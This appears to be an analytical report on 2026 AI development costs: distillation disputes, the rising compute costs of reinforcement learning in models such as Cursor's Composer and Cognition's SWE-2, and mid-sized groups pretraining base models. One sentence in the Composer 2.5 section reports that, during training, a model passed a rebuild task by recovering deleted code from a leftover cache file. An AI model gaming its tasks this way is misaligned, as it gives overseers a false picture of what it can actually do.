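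Distillation has also continued. Many Chinese companies have turned to Google's Gemini since Anthropic and OpenAI cracked down, according to The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*. Lambert wrote in February that fully restricting distillation seemed almost impossible, and so far he looks right about the industry as a whole. Individual companies seem able to make their own models much harder to copy, but developers can still learn from any strong model that is poorly defended.

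### Who may train on whose outputs

The terms of service for the Claude and GPT platforms generally forbid customers from using them to build competing language models. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert writes that companies have seldom enforced this rule. Before the accusations against Chinese companies, he knew of only one prominent case of a company losing access. He thinks most start-ups and research groups have very likely trained on outputs from Claude, GPT or Gemini to some extent. Asked in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, Musk answered "Partly."

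Anthropic's restrictions now go beyond its terms. Its June system card, quoted in Willison (2026), says the company limits how well Claude helps with frontier model development, such as building pretraining pipelines. A group developing its own model could therefore get worse answers from Claude even if it hasn't copied anything.

Breaking the terms isn't necessarily illegal. LawAI, a legal research organisation, argues that the conduct Anthropic and others describe is very unlikely to support a trade secret claim under current US law. It considers the use of false identities to get around access limits the more serious legal question. The US government is also considering measures outside the courts. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over covert, industrial-scale distillation, according to a Reuters investigation published in Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI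 models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft.

Lambert accepts that companies should stop people from extracting reasoning they meant to hide, but he wants to call such extraction jailbreaking or abuse. He fears that the phrase "distillation attack" will turn lawmakers against distillation, which nearly everyone in the industry uses. At the time, a bill had left committee in the US Congress, and legislators were questioning American companies that build on Chinese models. He worries that vague legal risks and paperwork would drive small developers away from Chinese models, which have no immediate substitutes, though he does not expect an outright ban on open models. Academics and small companies would lose the most, while the Chinese companies would probably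 carry on.

He also reports the investor Kevin Xu's argument that distillation may suit the leading American companies, because rivals who depend on it never learn the techniques needed to take the lead. A commenter quoted by unwire.hk after the October defences similarly thought that Chinese companies had spent so much on distillation that they had neglected other research. Neither offers measurements, and Beren's account of strong Chinese work on RL is evidence against their view.

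Training on an open-weight model's outputs avoids most of this dispute. DeepSeek's licence for R1 explicitly allows it, but Meta's for Llama 2 forbade using that model's outputs to improve other language models. Lambert says Nvidia's latest Nemotron models, whose post-training data Nvidia has published, are largely distilled from Chinese open-weight models. The trainer sees the teacher's full reasoning and can use strict distillation, and no developer can close the trainer's account. The teacher may be weaker than the best closed model, but Lambert finds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. A group without the hardware to run Kimi K3 can buy its answers from any company that hosts it.

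## Whether reinforcement learning is making improvement expensive

If Lambert and Beren are right, a model that has learned from Kimi K3's answers still needs its own RL to catch up with the best models. RL has become a large expense. In 2023 Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically used less than 1% as much compute as pretraining. In 2026 Cursor used several times as much compute to improve an open model as its developer had used to make it. If useful improvements now generally need that much compute, free weights are worth far less to a group with $1 million.

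### How RL uses hardware

Most large-scale RL uses tasks that a computer can check, such as repairing a program until it passes its tests. One round of training works roughly like this:

1. The training software puts the model in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, with the broken code and some tools.
2. The model attempts the repair several times, say eight. Each attempt is a long series of tokens containing its reasoning, commands and edits.
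3. The tests score each attempt 1 if the repair works and 0 if it does not. Suppose two of the eight work.
4. The software subtracts the group's average, here 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25.
5. It adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and the tokens in the failed ones less likely.
6. It copies the new weights to the machines that generate attempts, and the next round begins.

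Most of the compute in reinforcement learning goes to writing the model's attempts at tasks. The model has to write each attempt one token at a time, and the chips spend much of their time fetching weights from memory instead of calculating. In pretraining the text already exists, so a chip can process thousands of tokens in parallel.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, account for this with a utilisation rate, the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run actually achieves:

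cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The table applies this formula to a run of 10²³ FLOP on Nvidia H800 chips at $2 an hour, using the midpoint of each utilisation range on a logarithmic scale.

| Type of training | Assumed utilisation | Middle value | Cost of 10²³ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning | 15–35% | 23% | $240,000 |
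| RL, range in the main text | 5–20% | 10% | $560,000 |
| RL, range in the appendix | 1–10% | 3.2% | $1.8 million |

Denain and Wu give two conflicting ranges for RL, and both are assumptions. The same amount of computation costs about 2 times as much in RL under one range and about 7 times as much under the other.

The sandboxes also cost money, and large runs need many of them. According to Help Net Security's *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026), the AI company Reflection spent four weeks on RL for its coding model Beam, using about 10,500 Nvidia GB300 chips. The model made more than 100 million attempts, and training and grading took about 1.3 billion sandboxes. Four weeks on that many chips is about 7 million chip-hours. At an assumed $3 to $5 per chip-hour, the chips alone would cost $21 million to $35 million, or at most 21 to 35 cents per attempt. A group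 with $1 million could pay for 3% to 5% of the chip time.

### What Cursor added to Kimi K2.5

Cursor launched its coding model Composer 2 in March 2026 without saying which model it had started from. After users found references to Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, Cursor vice president Lee Robinson said that about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the base model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Moonshot confirmed the connection and said that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks under an authorised commercial partnership (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026).

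For Composer 2.5, Cursor started again from the same version of Kimi K2.5. Cursor's *介绍 Composer 2.5*, a product page, puts the share of compute that went into "additional training and RL" at 85%. Cursor therefore added about 3 times the base model's compute for Composer 2 and 5.7 times for Composer 2.5:

| Model | Compute added to the base model, as a multiple of the base model's own | Who gives the figure |
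|---|---|---|
| Typical fine-tuning in 2023 | under 0.01 | Davidson and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1, RL stage | about 0.2, measured by cost | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Composer 2 | about 3 | Cursor, through eWeek |
| Composer 2.5 | about 5.7 | Cursor |

The rise is large, but the rows measure slightly different things. Cursor's figures include continued pretraining, so RL's share is smaller than they suggest, by an unknown amount. It is also unclear whether Cursor counts calculations or chip time. RL uses chips less efficiently, so its share of chip time would be larger than its share of calculations. Cursor had a reason to emphasise its own contribution, because users had just discovered that it had left out Moonshot's.

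Cursor's percentages probably leave out experiments and abandoned runs. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, and for 22.6% of MiniMax's and 12.3% of Zhipu's over roughly the following year. If Cursor resembles these companies, developing Composer cost several times as much as the final run alone.

### The Composer recipe

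According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 after testing how well candidate models predicted Cursor's own code, what they knew about programming and how well they tracked a program's state. It also considered how efficiently each would run. It then trained Kimi K2.5 in two phases.

The first was continued pretraining on a dataset that was mostly code. Cursor used most of the compute on sequences of 32,000 tokens, then moved to sequences of 256,000, and finished with a short round of supervised fine-tuning on coding tasks.

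The second phase was RL in a copy of the Cursor product, with the same tools that customers' models use. Graders rewarded correct and concise code. Cursor also added a penalty for long attempts that rises quickly at first and then more slowly, which pushes the model to finish easy jobs fast but lets it work longer on hard ones. Cursor trained on each task only once, switched to harder tasks as the model improved, and updated all the weights instead of using LoRA.

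Cursor also tested whether continued pretraining makes later RL more effective. It trained three versions of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with different amounts of continued pretraining, then gave each the same fine-tuning and RL run. The better a version predicted Cursor's code before RL, the higher it scored after a fixed number of RL steps. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in chess models of up to 1 billion parameters. Three versions of one model are not much evidence, but they suggest that a group paying for RL gets more out of it with a stronger base model.

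Composer 2 also bears on the dispute over whether RL teaches a model anything new. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, base models overtook their RL-trained versions once both had many attempts at each problem. In Cursor's run, the average score and the best score among several attempts both rose throughout training. Sasha Rush of Cursor takes this as a sign that the model was learning new ways to solve problems (Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*). Cursor's run was far larger and used long coding tasks instead of maths questions, so both findings could be right.

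The gains over the base model depended on the test:

| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5, tested by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, reported by Moonshot | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench, version 3 | 36.0 | – | 61.3 | – |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 | 79.8 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 | 69.3 |

On a later and harder version of CursorBench, Composer 2.5 scored 63.2 and Composer 2 scored 52.2.

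The biggest improvement, 25 points, was on Cursor's own benchmark, built from its engineers' coding sessions. The tasks have short, vague instructions and require changes to a median of 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in two popular public benchmarks. Since Cursor trained the model in its own product and wrote the test, some of the gain may come from learning Cursor's tools. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public bug-fixing benchmark, Composer 2 scored less than a point above Moonshot's figure for the base model. Cursor's extra compute helped most on work that Moonshot had not prepared the model for.

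Composer 2.5 also did well in outside testing. It scored 63 on Artificial Analysis' index of coding agents, compared with 67 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 65 for GPT-5.5 at their highest settings, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* in the newsletter *The Batch*. The fast version of Composer 2.5 cost $0.44 per task, while Opus cost $4.14. Newer models have since replaced Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

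The 11-point gain of Composer 2.5 over Composer 2 can't be credited to compute alone, because the training tasks also changed. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before. In one kind, an agent deletes a feature from a working program and the model has to rebuild it. These tasks had loopholes, and in one case the model recovered a deleted part of the code from a leftover cache file.

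### Ord's argument and Epoch AI's reply

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that RL is inefficient for a more fundamental reason than idle chips. He estimates how much information a model can receive for each token it processes during training.

In pretraining, the model predicts each token and then sees the actual one. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits of information, but much of any text is predictable, so Ord estimates that the model gets about 3 bits per token for most of the run. In RL with pass-or-fail scoring, the model gets at most one bit for a whole attempt. That is at most 0.0001 bits per token for a 10,000-token attempt and 0.000001 for a million-token attempt. Ord puts the overall loss at a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000 and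 expects it to grow as models take on longer tasks.

These are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord says they may matter less than they seem to. Graders can give partial credit, which carries more information, and one bit about whether a repair worked may be more useful than many bits about the wording of a web comment. He expects the main effect to be that RL makes models very good at the tasks they train on and adds little elsewhere. That would matter little to a small group that wants one skill. Some skills do spread, though. Help Net Security reports that Beam got better at web browsing during a phase of RL that included no browsing tasks.

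Ord's other estimate is of how much a model improves with more RL compute. It comes from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model, and Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) explains the calculation. Using 100 times more compute to answer questions raised the model's score on AIME, the school maths competition, from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times more compute for RL raised it from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase in RL compute raised the score roughly half as much, so going from 20% to 80% through RL would take about four tenfold increases instead of two, or 10,000 times more compute. Ord found that comparisons of o1, o3 and GPT-5 broadly agreed with this estimate.

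Epoch AI accepts that answering-time compute is often the more efficient choice for tasks a model can already solve, but doubts the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the charts' compute axes, and the lines are based on only a few points. Newer algorithms also achieve more with the same compute. In one study, at a much smaller scale than o1, Scaled RL improved more than twice as fast with each increase in compute as GRPO, a widely used alternative. If that held for o1, the 10,000-fold figure would fall to about 100. Epoch AI also thinks OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient when it was still a small part of training costs.

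They disagree as well about what happens after training. Ord argues that RL mostly pays off by teaching models to make use of longer answers, which makes every use more expensive. Epoch AI replies that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, a score of about 27% took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December, at about a third of the cost. Developers can also use RL to keep answers short. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, trains with the reward

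R = S − λC

where S is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails, C is the cost of the attempt, and λ sets how much cost matters. According to Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), the resulting model's medium setting costs 81% less per task than Cognition's previous model and scores higher, though it also starts from a stronger base.

On Ord's reading of the o1 chart, each tenfold increase in RL compute adds about 16 points on AIME, whether spending goes from $10,000 to $100,000 or from $10 million to $100 million. For small groups, this shape matters more than the exact slope, because it makes small RL runs good value but leaves a group that spends a hundredth of what a competitor spends on the same base model about 33 points behind. Better algorithms would make small runs more useful, but they would also widen that gap if they steepened the whole curve. The o1 data are two years old,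 and the trend may not hold at very small budgets.

### RL on a small budget

Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-R1's RL stage, about $1 million, is at the top of a less-resourced actor's budget. Smaller models need less. In Snowflake's *Arctic-SWE*, researchers used RL to teach two small models to fix software bugs:

| Model size | SWE-bench Verified, before and after | SWE-bench Pro, before and after |
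|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 47.4% → 65.0% | 25.0% → 38.3% |
| 9 billion parameters | 56.2% → 65.7% | 31.9% → 39.6% |

Before RL, the larger model led by about 9 points on the first benchmark and 7 on the second. Afterwards it led by about 1 point on each. This is evidence against the view that a better base model keeps its lead when both models get the same training. Among chess models, however, the stronger ones gained more. Both of Snowflake's models may have reached the limits of the same training tasks. SWE-bench Verified is also a poor measure by now. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* notes that OpenAI stopped reporting it after finding that leading models could reproduce the official fixes from memory.

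Snowflake also found that cheap RL is easy to get wrong. It tried two public recipes on 160 tasks that the smaller model could already solve some of the time, and both reached a success rate of about 70%. One then collapsed by the eleventh pass through the tasks, and the other dropped from 70% to 36% within two updates before recovering. A small group has to pay for runs that go wrong like this as well as the one that works. Snowflake also found that nearly a third of the tasks in the public datasets accepted a wrong repair as correct. The company sells training services, so it gains if customers see RL as difficult to do alone.

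LoRA lowers some of the costs of RL, but the full model still has to generate every token of every attempt. This generation is the largest expense, and it falls only when customers share a host's machines.

On-policy distillation addresses the problem Ord identified by having a teacher model correct the student's own attempts token by token. An attempt of 10,000 tokens produces 10,000 corrections instead of one score. The teacher only has to read the attempt, which is much faster than writing one.

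Cursor used a version of this method that needs no stronger teacher. If the model tries to use a tool that doesn't exist during a task with hundreds of steps, that one mistake barely affects the final score. The training software therefore goes back to that step, inserts a reminder listing the available tools, and calculates what the model would have done with the reminder. It then adjusts the weights so the model behaves that way without the reminder. Cursor used this alongside ordinary RL, so its example shows how to get more from each attempt but doesn't show how to avoid the large run.

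### Starting from a model that has already had RL

Most people who download a leading open model never face these costs, because the developer has already paid for the RL. Cognition's results give some idea of what that is worth. Its earlier model, SWE-1.7, came from RL on a base model about a third the size of Kimi K3. For SWE-2, it ran RL on Kimi K3, which Moonshot had already trained extensively on coding tasks. Cognition reports these scores:

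| Benchmark | SWE-1.7 | Kimi K3 as released | SWE-2 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 42.0% | 44.2% | 50.0% | 53.3% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 37.7% | 68.5% | 73.0% | 74.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 81.5% | 88.3% | 92.8% | 89.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 7.6% | 21.5% | 27.3% | 57.9% |

Before Cognition trained it, Kimi K3, a free download, beat SWE-1.7, a coding model Cognition had paid to specialise, on all four benchmarks. Cognition's RL on K3 then added 4.5 to 5.8 points, which was less than K3's original lead over SWE-1.7 on three of the four. The resulting model, SWE-2, was still 30 points behind Astra on Terminal-Bench 4, the hardest of the benchmarks. These are Cognition's own figures, and FrontierCode is its own benchmark, but the company had no reason to make its old model look weak against a free download.

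According to Help Net Security, Beam scored 80.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, behind three other open-weight models: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (90.6), Kimi K3 (88.3) and GLM-5.2 (81.0). Beam uses far less compute per token than Kimi K3, so it may still be worth having. But someone who only wants the highest score of the four can download DeepSeek V4.1 Flash without paying for an RL run like Reflection's. Reflection also planned to publish Beam's weights in October 2026, which would give others the benefit of its RL for free.

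So the growing cost of RL falls mainly on companies trying to beat the best released model on tasks its developer has already trained it for. Cursor and Cognition, which both sell coding tools, have customers to pay for this. A small group that wants a model for a subject the developer neglected is in a better position, because the model has more room to improve, as Kimi K2.5 had on Cursor's own tasks. The group is more likely to struggle to find tasks with reliable graders. But if each attempt takes the model hours, even a narrow project could quickly cost $1 million.

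These results don't show whether small budgets are becoming less effective relative to large ones, because each company reported the outcome of one large programme and not what a tenth or a hundredth of the spending would have achieved. A useful test would take several generations of open models, say Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K3, and spend $10,000, $100,000, $1 million and $10 million on RL for each, using the same published recipe. The testers would include failed runs in the cost and measure the gain over the released model on tasks that neither they nor the developer had used for training. If the gain from $100,000 shrank with each generation while the gain from $10 million held steady, small budgets would be becoming less effective relative to large ones. If both gains shrank together, the reason would be that developers were doing more of the work before release.

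## Whether mid-sized organisations can pretrain their own base models

An organisation that improves released models relies on other companies to keep releasing them. A mid-sized organisation, with up to about $500 million to spend on models, could instead pretrain its own base model. Several companies and public programmes have tried since late 2024, with very mixed results.

### Three costs behind one model

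News reports usually give the cost of the final training run, which produces the released model. Before that run, the developer pays for experiments: small trial runs, generated training data, and abandoned models. It also pays its staff and buys or cleans data.

Denain and Wu estimated what share of research compute went to final runs at three companies. For two of them, MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai), they used filings the companies made before listing in Hong Kong in January 2026. They compared about a year of spending on research compute with the estimated cost of the final runs for models released over a year starting one quarter later, because companies pay for research months before a model comes out.

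| Company | Spending period | Research compute | Share for final runs | Final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
| Zhipu | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

Suppose a company plans a final run that costs $10 million. If that run takes the same share of research compute spending as at MiniMax (22.6%), the company's research compute will cost about $44 million in total. At Zhipu's share (12.3%), it will cost about $81 million. Salaries and most data costs are extra.

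These shares are rough. MiniMax's depends heavily on the training cost of one video model, Hailuo 02, which Denain and Wu estimate at $18 million, with a range of $5 million to $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers the share to 12.2%, but that is too low because Denain and Wu could not also exclude video research from the total. Zhipu's total covers only compute rented from other firms, so its true share may be below 12.3%.

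A newcomer might also need fewer experiments than a leader, since it can read what worked elsewhere. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs for this reason. MiniMax fits this expectation and Zhipu doesn't, but Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, the base model behind R1. Its technical report put the cost of training at $5.576 million, which many people took as the price of building a leading model. DeepSeek had used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for about two months and priced each chip-hour at an assumed rent of $2:

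| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2.664 million | $5.33 million |
| Further training on longer texts | 0.119 million | $0.24 million |
| Fine-tuning and RL | 0.005 million | $0.01 million |

DeepSeek wrote in the report that this sum covered only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and the price of buying chips rather than renting them. If V3's final run accounted for the same share of research compute as final runs did at MiniMax or Zhipu, the research compute behind it cost about $25 million to $45 million. That is still much less than OpenAI spent, and a mid-sized organisation could afford it if it already had a team as good as DeepSeek's.

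### Recent attempts

Few developers publish a price, but anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of training data can estimate the compute:

pretraining FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Running the model on one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more per parameter. In a mixture-of-experts model, only the parameters active for that token count.

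| Model | Release | Parameters, total / active | Tokens | Estimated FLOP | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion / 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2,048 H800s |
| Apertus | September 2025 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 4,096 GH200s |
| Olmo 3 | November 2025 | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 1,024 H100s |
| Trinity Large | January 2026 | 400 billion / 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 2,048 B300s |
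| Inkling | July 2026 | 975 billion / 41 billion | 45 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | GB300s |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 1.05 trillion / about 50 billion | – | – | about 4,000 Nvidia GPUs |

At the middle of Denain and Wu's range for how efficiently pretraining uses chips, 10²³ FLOP costs about $240,000. At that rate, pretraining V3 would cost $7.9 million, compared with DeepSeek's own figure of $5.3 million. Pretraining Olmo 3 would cost $2.5 million, while the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the American non-profit that made it, estimated $2.75 million for 56 days on its chips, including post-training. So the method is probably right to within a factor of two. It gives about $15 million for Apertus and $27 million for Inkling, though Inkling should have cost less because it was trained on newer chips.

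Ai2 and the Swiss universities and supercomputing centre behind Apertus publish their data and training code as well as their weights, and the highest test score was not their main aim. Artificial Analysis, an independent AI testing company, gives the current Olmo models and Apertus its joint highest openness score, 89 out of 100. Apertus was also trained on text in more than 1,000 languages. A Swiss ministry that wants to know what data a model was trained on can't find that out for Kimi K3, however well that model does on tests.

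Arcee, a San Francisco company with 30 employees, used to make its money by post-training other companies' models for customers such as SK Telecom. According to Data Phoenix, it started pretraining its own models to stop relying on other developers and to reassure customers who were worried about Chinese models. Before Trinity Large, it had never trained a model on that scale.

Sources disagree about how much Trinity cost. VentureBeat reports that Arcee committed $20 million, nearly half of all the money it had raised, to a single 33-day run. Glenn Lockwood writes in his technical notes on the model that the $20 million covered four models over six months, including salaries, data, storage and operations. Lockwood's account is more plausible, because running 2,048 chips for 33 days takes 1.6 million chip-hours, which would cost $5 million to $8 million at an assumed $3 to $5 each. If the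 run alone had cost $20 million, Arcee would have paid more than $12 per chip-hour.

According to Lockwood, the final pretraining run accounted for 25–40% of Arcee's total spending, including salaries. That share is larger than MiniMax's, even though MiniMax's total excludes salaries, so Arcee must have run few experiments. Some of Arcee's earlier runs had failed, Lockwood infers from the design changes between the smaller Trinity models and the large one.

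Mistral, by contrast, trains on its own machines. It says it used about 4,000 Nvidia GPUs for Large 4, a third to a half as many as its Chinese competitors, according to Punto Informatico's *Mistral Large 4*. It trained the previous version, a 675-billion-parameter model released in December 2025, on 3,000 H200s. Renting 4,000 chips at $3 to $5 an hour each would cost about $9 million to $14 million a month. Buying them takes far more money up front. In March 2026 Mistral borrowed $830 million to install 13,800 GB300 chips near Paris, or about $60,000 per chip, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs. Investors recently valued the company at €21 billion, so it is mid-sized only in the compute it puts into each model.

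Thinking Machines is also well funded. It raised $2 billion within about five months of its founding in February 2025, according to Wikipedia's *Thinking Machines Lab*. The Indian Express' *What is Thinking Machines' first AI model 'Inkling'* reports that it has about 200 staff. At an assumed $500,000 per person, the staff would cost $100 million a year, several times the estimated cost of pretraining Inkling.

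Pretraining a base model doesn't make a developer fully independent of other developers' models. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) describes a model trained from scratch, but the model's post-training began with synthetic data from open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5, according to Sebastian Raschka's notes on the design. Most of the post-training compute then went into RL, with more than 30 million attempts at tasks. The company said its next model would use only its own post-training data. Olmo 3's recipe also included distillation, and Anthropic has accused MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs.

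### How close these models came to the leaders

Version 5.0.1 of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index combines nine tests and gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general knowledge (*Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*). Artificial Analysis changed the tests several times in 2026, and Raschka (2026) warns that a difference between scores from two versions may come from the tests instead of the models. For example, Xiaomi's open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46 on version 4.3.2 in October and 30 on version 5.0.1 in November.

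The table therefore compares each model only with the leaders on the same version, at about the same time.

| Model | Compared in | Version | Score | Best open-weight model | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity Large Thinking | April 2026 | 4.0 | 32 | 54 (Kimi K2.6, MiMo-V2.5-Pro) | 60 (GPT-5.5) |
| Inkling | July 2026 | 4.1 | 41 | 51 (GLM-5.2) | 61 (Claude Opus 5) |
| Inkling 2 Small | November 2026 | 5.0.1 | 31 | 46 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 65 (Claude Fable 5.2) |
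| Mistral Large 4 | November 2026 | 5.0.1 | 26 | 46 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 65 (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| K2 Horizon | November 2026 | 5.0.1 | 18 | 46 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 65 (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| Beam | November 2026 | 5.0.1 | 18 | 46 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 65 (Claude Fable 5.2) |

Trinity's score comes from a June copy of the ranking, MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), and the April leaders come from Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). The July leaders come from an automated summary by Performance Golf (2026), which is a weak source. The summary is plausible, though, because Artificial Analysis (2026) listed the best closed model at 60 in June.

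None of these models matched the best open-weight model of its month, and the best closed models were further ahead. Trinity was 22 points behind the leading open-weight models in April. Data Phoenix reports that Trinity's base version roughly equalled or slightly beat Meta's Llama, which Arcee's customers could already download.

Inkling came closer. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling, the new leading U.S. open weights model* (2026) put it 3 points ahead of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and 17 ahead of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but 10 points behind GLM-5.2 on the July figures. Its developer, Thinking Machines, called it "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed" and recommended it as a base for customisation.

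Thinking Machines Lab's second generation did better against most rivals than its first. Inkling 2 Small has 594 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active. *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) credits the improvement to more efficient pretraining and one large RL run, among other changes. The model scored 31 in Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich von Modellen mit offenen Gewichten*, which compares open-weight models, against 33 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 32 for GLM-5.3. Only Kimi K3.1 Pro was far ahead, and it uses about six times as many active parameters.

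Mistral hoped Large 4 would be the best open-weight model, at least outside China. In October, *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Tom's Hardware) listed five Chinese open models with higher scores, including GLM-5.3-Flash, which has less than a third of Large 4's parameters. Artificial Analysis ranked Large 4 the best model from outside the United States and China, but Inkling 2 Small and the leading Chinese models all scored higher in November.

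Mistral also presents Large 4 as a specialist in cybersecurity, finance and law. It scored 82% on CyberGym, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, which Mistral says is the highest of any model. GPT-6 Astra scored 0% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1%, but both declined some of the tasks, so they are a poor comparison. Large 4 didn't lead on an average of three security tests, where it scored 50, the same as GLM-5.3-Flash, and MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 56.

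Beam and K2 Horizon did worse than a much smaller free model. Reflection's Beam, with 501 billion parameters, and the Institute of Foundation Models' K2 Horizon, with 375 billion, both scored 18 on this index. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B scored 20, even though Reflection had paid for a very large RL run on Beam. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Beam, because Reflection aimed it at coding, which is a quarter of the index, and it is fast and cheap to run for its size. But a customer who wants general ability would do better with the Qwen model, which fits on a gaming graphics card.

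### Training over the internet

Groups that can't afford a cluster could in principle pool chips located in different places. Ordinary training makes this impractical because the chips exchange updates after every step, and the internet is far slower than the cables inside a data centre.

In 2024, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on one trillion tokens with machines on three continents. Each site trained its own copy for 100 steps before combining its changes with the others', and sent each number in 8 bits instead of 32. Together these cut the traffic between sites about 400-fold (100 × 4). The run used up to 112 H100 chips and took 42 days.

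That proved the method at a small scale. By the formula above, INTELLECT-1 took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 1/20 of the compute for Trinity Large and 1/180 of that for Inkling. Nous Research developed its own way of compressing the traffic, and in 2025 it set out to pretrain a 40-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens over a network of volunteers' machines. That would take about 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than DeepSeek-V3. But its best-known models, the Hermes series, are fine-tuned versions of other developers' base models, such as Llama 3.1.

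Spreading training across many sites doesn't reduce the total computation, so somebody still has to supply chips worth millions of dollars. It helps a group whose supporters already own the chips, or one that can get cheap chips only in small numbers and in many places.

### Companies that build on others' models

Prime Intellect itself went back to using another developer's weights for INTELLECT-3, released in November 2025. It post-trained Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air on a single cluster of 512 H200 chips. Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, stopped pretraining its own large models after Google hired its founders in 2024. Its interim chief executive blamed the cost, and the company now post-trains open models. Its customers want entertaining conversation, so a better general model would add little value over a free one.

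After building Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, Cursor moved to training a model from scratch on the computers of its new owner, SpaceX. Cursor had revenue, users' data and experience of very large training runs. It was already using several times the base model's compute for further training, so pretraining its own base model no longer added much to the total cost. But Cursor had the help of a much richer company, so its move doesn't show that a mid-sized organisation could do the same alone.

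### What a given budget buys

An organisation can pretrain a competitive model in some specialised fields for about $1 million. For example, the chip time for NovelAI's latest anime image model would cost $0.8 million to $1.3 million at $3 to $5 per chip-hour. That excludes the experiments for the model and NovelAI's previous years of practice.

A training run for a language model like Olmo 3 costs about $3 million, or $12 million to $22 million including research compute, if research takes the same share of compute as at the two Chinese companies. Olmo 3 was among the best models of its size when it came out. But large companies give away small models most freely, so a group that pretrains one to get the highest score is competing with the next Qwen. It needs another reason to pretrain, such as control over the training data or support for a language that Alibaba neglects.

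Arcee spent $20 million on a large general model that was well behind the free ones. The spending also gave Arcee a base model it controls and a team that knows how to train the next one. Interconnects praises Arcee for publishing "true base models", which are saved before any fine-tuning and can be adapted more freely by outsiders.

An organisation spending between about $100 million and $500 million a year could train a general model that competes with the best open-weight ones. The main evidence comes from MiniMax and Zhipu. MiniMax's research compute cost $141 million over a year, and in June 2026 its M3 model shared the lead among open-weight models, with 44 points on version 4.1 of the index. Zhipu's research compute cost $216 million, and its GLM-5.2 led the open-weight models in July. These figures end in 2025, and both companies' spending has probably risen since. Both had also trained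 many models before. On the same version of the index, M3 trailed the best closed models by 16 points in June, and GLM-5.2 trailed them by 10 in July.

An organisation at the top of the range would struggle to go further. If half of a $500 million budget went to research compute, final runs would get $31 million to $57 million a year at the same shares. That would cover one or two pretraining runs the size of Inkling's, before any spending on RL. OpenAI spent roughly ten times as much on final runs in 2024.

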